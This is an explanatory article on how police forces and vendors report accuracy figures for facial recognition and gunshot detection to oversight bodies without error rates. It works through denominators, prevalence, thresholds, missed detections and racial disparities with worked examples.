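# Success rates reported to AI oversight bodies without error rates

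## The counts behind a success rate

Between June and October 2026, the Western Australia Police Force scanned 1,380,882 faces with live facial recognition cameras. Its public web page about the trial, *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, lists 9 incorrect alerts. The force expressed the incorrect alerts as 0.00065% of faces scanned, "reflecting a high level of system accuracy".

Organisations report figures like this when they have to account to others for an automated system. Police forces give them to commissioners and councils, and makers of medical devices give them to regulators. AI laboratories include them in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The headline rate is the single favourable percentage that comes first in such a report, and the overseer is the body that has to approve, fund, permit or review the system. A headline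 rate can be correct and still leave an overseer unable to work out how often the system fails. A system that answers yes or no can raise a false alarm or miss something, and one percentage rarely covers both. The Western Australian figure covers only false alarms, not how many wanted people passed the cameras without setting off an alert.

### Four outcomes

Live face recognition compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and flags a face when the resemblance is close enough. Each passer-by is either on the watchlist or not, and either flagged or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The University of Florida's *Understanding Key Classification Metrics* (2025), a guide to reading the results of AI prediction models, sorts diagnoses into the same four categories. They also apply to systems that detect tumours, gunshots or harmful requests to a chatbot.

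Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and the police want 100 of them. The system flags 90% of the wanted people and 1% of everyone else.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 999 false positives (FP) | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 98,901 true negatives (TN) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

False positives are false alarms, and false negatives are misses. All the usual rates divide some of these counts by a total, the denominator, and a lot depends on which total is used. The formulas below are standard, and *Notions*, a University of Szeged teaching slide, lists them together.

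| Measure | Formula | In the invented crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 98,901 ÷ 99,900 = 99% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 999 ÷ 99,900 = 1% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 90 ÷ 1,089 = 8.3% |
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 98,991 ÷ 100,000 = 99.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of wanted people whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Doctors call precision the positive predictive value, and British police call sensitivity the true recognition rate. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the professional guidance for UK forces, also has a "false alert rate", which divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera,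 wanted or not. In a crowd with so few wanted people, it is almost the same as the false positive rate (0.999% against 1%).

So it is correct both that the system is 99% accurate and that about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong. Accuracy is high because it includes the 98,901 people who were never of interest and whom the system ignored, and they far outnumber everyone else. An officer standing next to the camera sees only the 1,089 flags, and 999 of those are for the wrong person.

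Accuracy has a more serious problem as a measure, because a camera that was switched off would have a higher accuracy than the working system. It would never flag anyone, so it would be right about all 99,900 people who are not wanted. Its accuracy would be 99.9% and its sensitivity would be zero.

In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposes the technology, in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*. The false positive rate was about 0.0003%, but the precision was zero because the only alert was false. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by late September the count had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one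 false match and with no arrests directly from face recognition. These counts don't show whether the cameras missed wanted people or no wanted person used those entrances.

### Why rarity matters

The reason precision collapses in the invented crowd is that wanted people are rare. The share of all cases that truly have the condition sought is the prevalence, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Keep the system exactly as it is and change only the crowd:

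| Wanted people per 100,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 94.5% |

Sensitivity is 90% and specificity 99% in every row. MedCalc's *Sensitivity and Specificity*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives the reason: each of those two rates comes from a single column of the table, the people with the condition or the people without it, so the relative size of the columns drops out. Precision takes one count from each column, and the size of the columns is then nearly everything. Written out with prevalence as p:

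precision = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, makes this quicker to work out in one's head. Here the ratio is 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that the person is wanted by 90. The odds go from 1 to 999 before the flag to 90 to 999 after it, which is the same 8.3% probability. For this system's flags to be right half the time, about 1.1% of the crowd would have to be wanted.

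A vendor can therefore test a product on 1,000 photographs, half of them of people on the list, and honestly report a precision of 99%. In the street the same product would manage 8%. Nor does a strict-looking ceiling on false alarms settle the matter. The College of Policing advises that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios, which in the invented crowd would cut the false alarms from 999 to about 100. That is still more than the 90 correct flags. (The Western Australian system, at 0.00065%, was far below this ceiling, and most of its alerts were right.)

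The columns are fixed only in the arithmetic, and a real system may well do worse on a new crowd. Poor light and half-hidden faces lower sensitivity whatever the prevalence. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of Parliament, reports that the error rate of live face recognition rises by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment.

### Thresholds and margins of error

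Most systems of this kind produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. POST gives 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the setting in some police systems. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a stricter setting in the invented crowd lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% and sensitivity to 70%. False alarms fall from 999 to 100, precision rises to 41% and accuracy rises to 99.9%, but the number of wanted people missed rises from 10 to 30. Anyone who sees only the false positive rate will think the system has simply improved. The Western Australia Police Force states that it uses a "conservative" threshold to minimise incorrect alerts. That is reasonable when the alternative is stopping innocent people, but it should prompt an overseer to ask more about misses. Some reports avoid the choice of threshold by giving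 a single number, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so the area under it summarises all of them and does not show how the system performs at the setting in use.

Every rate from a test is also only an estimate, because another batch of cases would have given a somewhat different answer. A confidence interval is the range of true rates compatible with the result, usually at the 95% level. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, points out that 90% sensitivity in 20 cases is different from 90% in 200. By the score interval, a standard formula, 18 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true sensitivity from about 70% to 97%, while 180 out of 200 narrow the range to between 85% and 93%. The invented trial had 100,000 people in it, but its sensitivity was calculated from only the 100 who were wanted,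 so the interval runs from 83% to 94%. Scanning another million people who are not wanted would not narrow it, because they are not in the denominator of that rate.

### Who the overseers are

Overseers decide different things. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a diagnostic device may be sold. The UK has no dedicated statute for police face recognition, and POST describes a patchwork of overseers: a Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, a separate commissioner for Scotland, the Information Commissioner's Office for data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for rights. Courts decide whether a particular use is lawful, often long after it began. Councils and assemblies approve funding or give political support. Some of the people who give permission work for the organisation seeking it. In UK police forces, a senior responsible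 officer sets the acceptable number of false alerts, and in Western Australia, an officer of at least superintendent rank must endorse each deployment.

Hardly any oversight bodies collect their own counts. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) addresses companies applying to sell a test, because the applicant supplies the study results and the agency reviews them. An AI laboratory likewise chooses what goes into its system card. In live face recognition, the operator owns the cameras, the watchlist and the logs. In Western Australia, the system immediately and automatically deletes the data of everyone it does not flag, which is good for privacy but prevents auditors from checking later for anyone on the watchlist whom the system missed.

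On 2 July 2026, London Assembly members Emma Best and Neil Garratt asked their colleagues, in the motion *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), to note that there had been "just 12 false alerts" from three million faces in 2025. The same count appears, in nearly the same words, in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police's statement on a High Court ruling that the motion welcomed. The Assembly examines the work of the Metropolitan Police, and these two members used the force's own count.

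*Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* (McConvey, 2026) reported in July, less than three weeks after the cameras went live, that the state's privacy commissioner had played no part in planning the trial. The trial has since moved to an evaluation that the police force describes as internal. The force has, however, published its privacy and equality assessments, a register of deployments with statistics by district, and the raw counts, without which the headline rate could not be checked.

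### Three different faults

An overseer may be unable to find an error rate because someone left it out, someone divided by the wrong total, or nobody measured it. Each problem needs a different remedy.

An omitted figure is one that somebody has on file but did not report. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical system knows about the 999 false alarms but reports only that the system "finds 90% of wanted people". The overseer can ask for the missing figures, and the operator should be able to supply them in an afternoon. Leaving out the number of cases or the confidence interval is the same fault.

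A percentage can be correct, with its count given, and still mislead because its denominator doesn't fit the reader's question. The 999 false alarms are 1% of the whole crowd but 92% of the flags. Western Australia's 9 incorrect alerts are 0.00065% of faces and 3.1% of the 292 alerts. The smaller figure is the right one for a passer-by wondering about the chance of a wrongful stop, and the force can fairly publish it. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the larger one. Readers can calculate that 3.1%, which is not a bad result either, because the force published both counts.

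An error that nobody measured is a much harder problem, and Western Australia's counts leave one open. Sorted into the four boxes, they give 9 false positives and, if every other alert was correct, 283 true positives. The remaining 1,380,590 scans are an unknown mix of true negatives and misses, so the system's sensitivity on those streets is unknown. The force points to tests of the algorithm by the UK's National Physical Laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those are serious tests, but the force itself describes the conditions as controlled, and the College of Policing advises British forces to treat the American tests as a starting point and measure the system on realistic data of their own.

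A UK government data release, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, covers checks at the port of Holyhead. It has columns for the watchlist, the threshold, correct and incorrect alerts, and faces seen, but none for misses. For one three-day deployment it lists 2,038 faces, no alerts and an incorrect alert rate of 0. A system that could not recognise anyone would have produced the same rate.

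To count a medical test's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, statisticians need a reference standard, which the FDA defines as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. They must apply it to people the test cleared as well as people it flagged. If they check only some of the subjects and then use the simple formulas for sensitivity and specificity, the results are biased, and a larger study does not remove the bias. Where no reference standard exists, the FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" with another test instead of sensitivity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

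Police who stop only the people their cameras flag can count correct and false alerts, but not the people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. The College of Policing's solution is to "seed" the watchlist with officers or staff, have them walk past the camera, and count how often it recognises them. This has to happen while the cameras are running. Once the deployment is over and the faces are gone, police cannot produce the number for an overseer who asks for it.

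## False alarms divided by everyone scanned: police face recognition

London's Metropolitan Police reports false alarms the way Western Australia does, as a share of every face its cameras scan. Its press statement *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which accompanied the force's annual report on the technology, gives a false alert rate of "just 0.0003%". Campaigners divide false alarms by the number of alerts and get a far larger percentage. Neither rate includes the wanted people the cameras fail to recognise.

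### From a face to an alert

Officers park a van with cameras at a location they have agreed in advance, as the Metropolitan Police describes it, and load a watchlist of photographs. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. When somebody walks into the stretch of pavement that the cameras cover, the "zone of recognition", the process runs like this:

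1. The software finds the face in the video. It drops the face if it is too small, too blurred or turned too far from the camera.
2. It makes a template of the face.
3. It compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If the best score reaches the threshold, the system raises an alert. If not, it deletes the passer-by's biometric data.
5. An operator looks at the two pictures and passes a plausible match to an officer in the street, who decides whether to approach the person.

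The software compares each face with thousands of others on a watchlist, and each comparison could produce a false match. The false positive rate therefore rises roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police uses. A rate reported without the watchlist size is hard to compare with other rates.

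### Ten false alerts, two denominators

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the force's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts. POST gives the split as 2,067 true and 10 false, with 962 arrests. Compare that with one operation at Oxford Circus in February 2020, which Big Brother Watch (2023) uses as its worked example:

| | London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | Oxford Circus, Feb 2020 |
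|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 8,600 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 8 |
| False alerts | 10 | 7 |
| False alerts ÷ faces | 0.0003% (1 in 315,000) | 0.08% (1 in 1,229) |
| False alerts ÷ alerts | 0.48% (1 in 208) | 87.5% (7 in 8) |

Seven in eight of the alerts from the Oxford Circus operation were false, but it would still have met the ceiling that the College of Policing published two years later, which allowed false alarms for up to 0.1% of everyone scanned.

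As with Western Australia's alerts, the rate per face is more useful to a passer-by, and the rate per alert to an officer. A force can also use the rate per face to estimate how many false alerts a crowd of a given size will produce. This rate does not vary with the number of wanted people in the crowd, which helps when comparing two pieces of software. The College of Policing uses the rate per face too, so the Metropolitan Police is following national guidance.

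Big Brother Watch argues that dividing false matches by everyone scanned, as the force does, makes the technology look much more accurate than it is. In its hypothetical example, an operation scans 100,000 people and produces 17 false matches and no true ones. The police could report an error rate of 0.017%, although every match was wrong. The railway trial that Liang described later came close to this, with one false match and no true ones among more than 500,000 faces. But the campaigners' rate, which divides false matches by all matches, is also limited, because it would still have been 100% if the trial had produced 500 false matches. Both rates are needed to show that the railway cameras wrongly flagged very few people and made no correct matches.

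The dispute is old. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reports that University of Essex researchers commissioned by the police studied six live trials and found that 81% of flagged suspects were false matches, while the police put their error rate at roughly one in 1,000. In the same study, 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were wrong. That rate, 64%, differs from the 81% because it excludes alerts on which officers did not act.

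Campaigners' totals need the same scrutiny as the police's. In May 2023 Big Brother Watch said that about 85% of matches since 2016 had been false. Its table of operations lists 150 false matches, 95 of them from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival alone. For operations from January 2022 onwards, it lists 3 false matches out of 19. The 85% was calculated correctly, but it mostly reflected software and practice that the force no longer used. A comparison that favours the police has a similar flaw. *Live facial recognition*, published by the local news site South West Londoner, reports that the false share of alerts fell by 99.36% between 2020 and 2025, from 87.5% to 0.56%. The 2020 figure is based on the eight alerts at Oxford Circus, which are compatible with an underlying false share anywhere from 53% to 98%.

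The choice of denominator matters less in recent figures than it used to. The share of alerts that were false, 0.48%, is low enough that the force could report it first. The force also reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. This is more than many operators disclose about their errors.

How the force decides that an alert is true still needs checking. In 2023, Big Brother Watch reported that its observers had seen people trigger alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that the force sometimes recorded these matches as true without further verification. If 1% of the 2,067 true alerts were mistakes, the false share of alerts would triple to 1.5%. The rate per face scanned would still be only 0.001%, so few readers would notice the change.

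The other figure is the number of arrests, 46% of alerts, which is easily mistaken for a measure of accuracy. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people the system flagged "were not wanted for arrest". That is a fair point about what the police use the cameras for, but it isn't evidence of misidentification, because the watchlist also includes people who must obey court conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, so most of those stops ended without an arrest even though the system had identified the people correctly.

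### The people the cameras missed

Neither calculation includes the people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. Counting them requires a seeded test like the one the College of Policing describes. However, the College also warns forces and vendors against focusing on the recognition rate, because trying to increase it can produce more false alerts than officers can manage.

Mansfield's study was a large test of this kind. In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent 405 people, recruited through agencies for film extras and from the police cadets, into the crowds at five real operations in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk through the zone, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when. The volunteers were not on the live watchlist, because alerts on them would have interrupted the police work. Instead, the laboratory replayed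 saved video against a watchlist that included them and about 178,000 custody photographs. To measure false positives, it removed the volunteers' photographs from the watchlist and replayed the video, so any match for a volunteer had to be wrong. Each rate is based on about 4,000 walks.

| Threshold | Walks on which the system recognised the person | False positives, 178,000 photographs | Estimate for 10,000 photographs |
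|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, looser face filters | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

The study's summary leads with 89% and one false alert in 6,000 people, both from the row with looser face filters. The second figure is an estimate. The test produced twelve false positives in 4,000 walks, and the study divided that rate by 17.8 because the test watchlist was 17.8 times as long as a working one. But the Metropolitan Police stated in April 2026 that it uses a threshold of at least 0.6 and "typically 0.64". At 0.64 the test produced no false positives, which fits the force's very low false alert rate in the street, and the system failed to recognise the volunteers on about one walk in five.

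If that 79% held in the street, 2,067 true alerts would imply about 550 times when someone on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. At 89% it would be about 255. These figures are illustrative, and the true number may well be higher, because all five days were bright and sunny and the laboratory told its volunteers to walk through the zone without looking down at their phones. People avoiding the police have no reason to cooperate in this way. Misses probably outnumber the ten false alerts many times over. A force may reasonably prefer misses, since a missed suspect does a passer-by no harm and a false alert can end in a wrongful stop. But an overseer cannot tell from London's headline rate that the force has made this choice, or how many misses result.

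The 89% is also an average over groups and conditions. Recognition fell to 83% on the most crowded day in Oxford Street, when the rate was 77% for people under 170 cm and 91% for taller people, presumably because others blocked the camera's view of shorter people. The rate for people under 21 was 84%, significantly lower than for older people, but most of them were cadets who attended on that same day, so the effects of age and crowding are hard to separate. Black women had the lowest rate of any combination of sex and ethnicity, 83% against 90% for everyone else. The p-value for that gap, the probability of one at least as large arising by chance if there were no real difference, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Mansfield therefore reports the gap as not statistically significant, which is correct by the convention fixed beforehand. POST's briefing for Parliament wrongly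 describes the study as showing "no difference in performance between different population groups".

Such gaps vary from product to product. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another company's software on the 2022 footage. Overall recognition was again 89%, at a threshold of 55 on that product's own scale. This time white men had the lowest rate (86%) and Black men the highest (94%), but those differences were not significant either. Fairness can also depend on the threshold, so a claim that software is fair is incomplete without it. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged the software not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000, because false positives differed significantly between groups and exceeded one in 1,000 in the worst-affected group.

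### Eight of the ten were Black

Eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts in London were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) quotes the force's annual report, which describes the figure as "based on a very small sample size" and any demographic imbalances as "not statistically significant". The quoted passage doesn't name a statistical test. The press statement omits the figure and cites independent testing that found consistent performance across groups.

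The claim can be checked with a standard calculation. Suppose the software is equally likely to raise a false alert on anyone who passes, whatever their ethnicity. Each false alert then has a probability q of falling on a Black person, where q is the Black share of the crowd. The number of Black people among ten false alerts follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of eight or more is

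45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰

| Black share of the crowd | Probability of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 4%, as in England and Wales | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| 13.5%, as in London at the 2021 census | 1 in 260,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 630 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level unless Black people make up at least about 49% of the crowd, or 44% under the stricter two-sided test. The small sample doesn't undermine this result, because the formula already accounts for there being only ten alerts. With so few alerts, the test could miss a modest difference, but this one is large enough to detect.

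The force attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts to operating in crime hotspots. South West Londoner found that almost half of the 2025 operations were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average, which means more than half were not. It therefore seems unlikely that Black people made up 44% or more of the three million faces scanned. But the people on a shopping street are not the same as the ward's residents, and the system deletes the data of everyone it does not match, so somebody would have to sample the video to find out.

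The force may have reached its answer by comparing the false alerts with all 2,077 alerts instead of with the crowd. If about half the people the system flagged were Black, eight out of ten false alerts being for Black people would not be statistically significant. This comparison tests whether an alert on a Black person is more likely to be wrong than an alert on someone else, which is worth knowing, but it does not show whether an innocent Black passer-by runs a higher risk of a false alert than an innocent white one. "Not statistically significant" therefore means little until the force says which denominator it used.

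A significant result also wouldn't prove that the algorithm itself is biased, though the effect on the person stopped is the same whatever the cause. False matches tend to be between faces from the same demographic group, so a watchlist with many Black faces will produce more false alerts on Black passers-by even if the software treats every pair of photographs alike. Jake Hurtfurt of Big Brother Watch makes a version of this argument in South West Londoner, blaming the make-up of the watchlist as well as the technology.

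Mansfield's test offers limited reassurance about racial bias. It produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.64, and at 0.60 only a handful of volunteers had one, too few to compare groups. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one false positive and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes Pete Fussey, a professor who has advised the UK government on police face recognition, as concluding that the force's claims about an absence of bias "are not substantiated by the facts in that report". The force's best reply is that it does not operate at 0.56. The laboratory recommended 0.6 or above to keep false positives, and with them the imbalance, very low.

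The headline rate of 0.0003% is an average across everyone scanned. If a fifth of the crowd were Black, the rate would be about 0.0013% for Black passers-by and 0.00008% for everyone else, a sixteenfold difference. Both rates are far below the College of Policing's ceiling, but an overseer with a duty to consider equality still needs to see them separately.

### What the High Court decided

In February 2024, before the year the annual report covers, the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court and lost on 21 April 2026.

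In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court ruled on whether the force's face recognition policy was lawful, not on the technology's accuracy. According to the court's press summary, the claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where they used the cameras and whom they looked for. The judges held that the policy was clear and constrained enough to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights. They stressed that they were not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness because the reports did not help with the legal question. The claimants brought no challenge under the public sector equality duty, and on the arguments it heard, the court was not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy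 unlawful.

The force's response treated these questions as one. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, repeated that the technology is "highly accurate" on the force's own data, and added that the judgment "shows that fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design". The court found clear rules and real safeguards, but it did not examine an error rate, so an overseer cannot use the judgment as evidence for one.

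### Searching the Police National Database

Police also search for faces after the event. An investigator takes a still from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone and compares it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million images in the collection and around 25,000 searches a month. The software comes from a different company, Cognitec, and returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. A false positive puts the wrong person from the database on a list of possible suspects, and usually does no harm to the unknown person in the picture.

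The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photographs of 401 volunteers from the 2022 exercise. The laboratory built a reference collection of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. But without a threshold the software also offers candidates for a person who is not in the collection, and every one of those is wrong. The threshold decides how often that happens:

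| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate of 2.7% greatly overstates the rate for white people and greatly understates it for Black people. The 5.5% rate for Black people is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The laboratory names its significance tests (Welch's t-test for two groups, analysis of variance for more) and gives the p-values, so readers can check what "significant" means. The difference between white people and the other two groups had a p-value below 0.001. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false positives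 but not every disparity. At that threshold, the software finds the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The laboratory adds, however, that who ends up on the candidate lists depends on whose pictures the police submit as well as on the algorithm. With equal numbers of searches from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. After the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, the shares were 9% and 29%. The reweighting doesn't alter the software's error rate for each group, but it greatly changes the number of people affected in each.

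The Home Office's summary of the test gives the success rate first. When the person is in the collection, the algorithm finds them in "over 99%" of searches at the threshold the police use. The summary doesn't give that threshold or a false positive rate. It describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and leaves the figures to the laboratory's report, which the Home Office published alongside it. The laboratory's figures imply that a hit rate of 99% or more requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At such thresholds, between 2.7% and a third or more of searches for people who are not in the collection return a false candidate. Those rates come from a collection of 180,000 photographs. The collection the police search is about a hundred times larger, so false candidates should be more common there at the same threshold.

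Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey obtained documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The laboratory's findings reached the chiefs in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller. Forces complained that the system now gave them fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning possible matches from 56% to 14%.

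At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to about 3,500. The forces treated the difference as lost leads. But a "possible match" can be right or wrong, and the percentages do not separate the two. In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost seven correct matches in every hundred and removed all the false positives, which would suggest that many of the lost leads were worthless. But the test used mostly good photographs, and correct matches from poor CCTV stills score lower, so the stricter setting may also have discarded many genuine leads. To know which mattered more, the council needed a sample of the lost matches that officers had followed up. The documents, as Wilding and Boffey report them, describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" but support this only with the volume of results.

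The findings became public on 4 December 2025. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was disappointed that nobody had told the office about the problem earlier and asked the Home Office for an urgent explanation. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said that the absence of known harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight depends on the timely publication of research.

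The Home Office replied that no decision rests on the algorithm alone, that trained people review every possible match, and that the police had reissued their guidance. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter, with work due to start by the end of March 2026. Human review is a safeguard, but an incomplete one. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but POST links retrospective face recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

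As a longer-term solution, the government had already bought a new algorithm, which it planned to test in operation early in 2026, with full use expected the same year. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias". The department's own summary makes the narrower claim that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old software also had such a setting for false positives, since the laboratory found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.85. The forces objected in 2024 that a stricter threshold gave them too few leads, so the new algorithm will be fairer in practice only if they accept the number of leads it produces at its fair settings.

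## Errors counted only when users report them: gunshot detection

Gunshot alerts are harder to check than face recognition alerts, which an officer can usually confirm or rule out within minutes of stopping someone. Officers who answer a gunshot alert often find an empty street, either because the shooter has gone or because the noise was a firework. The maker of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that more than 170 police departments use, says it is 97% accurate with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Both figures count an alert as correct unless the police report it as an error. In New York, where the police have tracked outcomes since 2015, officers have confirmed about one in six alerts.

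Cities are still buying the technology without knowing which figure is more accurate. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reported on 3 December that Phoenix had renewed its contract despite limited data showing that such systems are effective.

### From a bang to a dispatch

The company, which changed its name from ShotSpotter to SoundThinking in 2023, puts microphones on buildings and lamp posts. New York has more than 2,000 of these microphones. When several pick up the same loud, sudden sound, one algorithm works out where it came from and another discards sounds that resemble fireworks or helicopters. A human reviewer at one of the company's Incident Review Centers then listens to each remaining recording, looks at the waveform and either publishes the sound as gunfire or dismisses it. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds.

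In New York, a published alert goes to the police department's operations division and then to the phones of officers in the precinct. In June 2023 the alert took 43 seconds on average to reach the police, and the first officers arrived 3 minutes and 50 seconds later.

The company calls a miss a "false negative" if the system picked up the gunshot but the software or a reviewer dismissed it, and a "missed" incident if the system never detected it.

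### How the 97% comes about

On a web page answering its critics, ShotSpotter described the 97% as "derived directly from police department reporting". SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, a reply to a group that campaigns against the system, explains that police agencies normally notify the company of errors "rather than confirm ShotSpotter alerts". It also gives the formula that the company's contracts use, which amounts to this:

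accuracy = 1 − (reported false alerts + reported misses) ÷ (all alerts + reported misses)

Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are false, and the police also report 20 shootings that it missed. The accuracy then depends on how many of the 300 false alerts officers bother to report:

| False alerts reported | "False positive rate" | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (all of them) | 30% | 68.6% |
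| 150 | 15% | 83.3% |
| 30 | 3% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 98.0% |

The system performs equally well in every row. With five reports, a product that is wrong in three alerts out of ten would match both of ShotSpotter's published figures. We therefore can't use the formula to rule out an error rate that high, but this doesn't show that ShotSpotter has one.

What the company calls its "false positive rate" is one minus precision, because it divides false alerts by all alerts. A rate of 0.5% is therefore a claim that 99.5% of alerts are gunfire.

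Police have much more reason to report a missed gunshot than a false alarm. They learn of a miss when somebody calls 911 or turns up wounded, and they want to know why they had no alert. After a false alarm, officers find nothing and leave, usually without proof that the system was wrong. The company's totals fit this pattern. It sent 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021, and its error rates imply about 2,400 reported false alerts and some 13,000 other errors, mainly missed gunfire and wrong locations.

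### What the commissioned audits checked

The company's main evidence for its accuracy is a series of audits it commissioned. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) compared a sample of the monthly scorecards the company sends its clients with the underlying records, found the data complete, and calculated an accuracy rate of 97.69% and a false positive rate of 0.36% for 2019 to 2021. A follow-up, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), found rates of 97.63% and 0.36% for 2022, and there is no reason to doubt the arithmetic in either audit.

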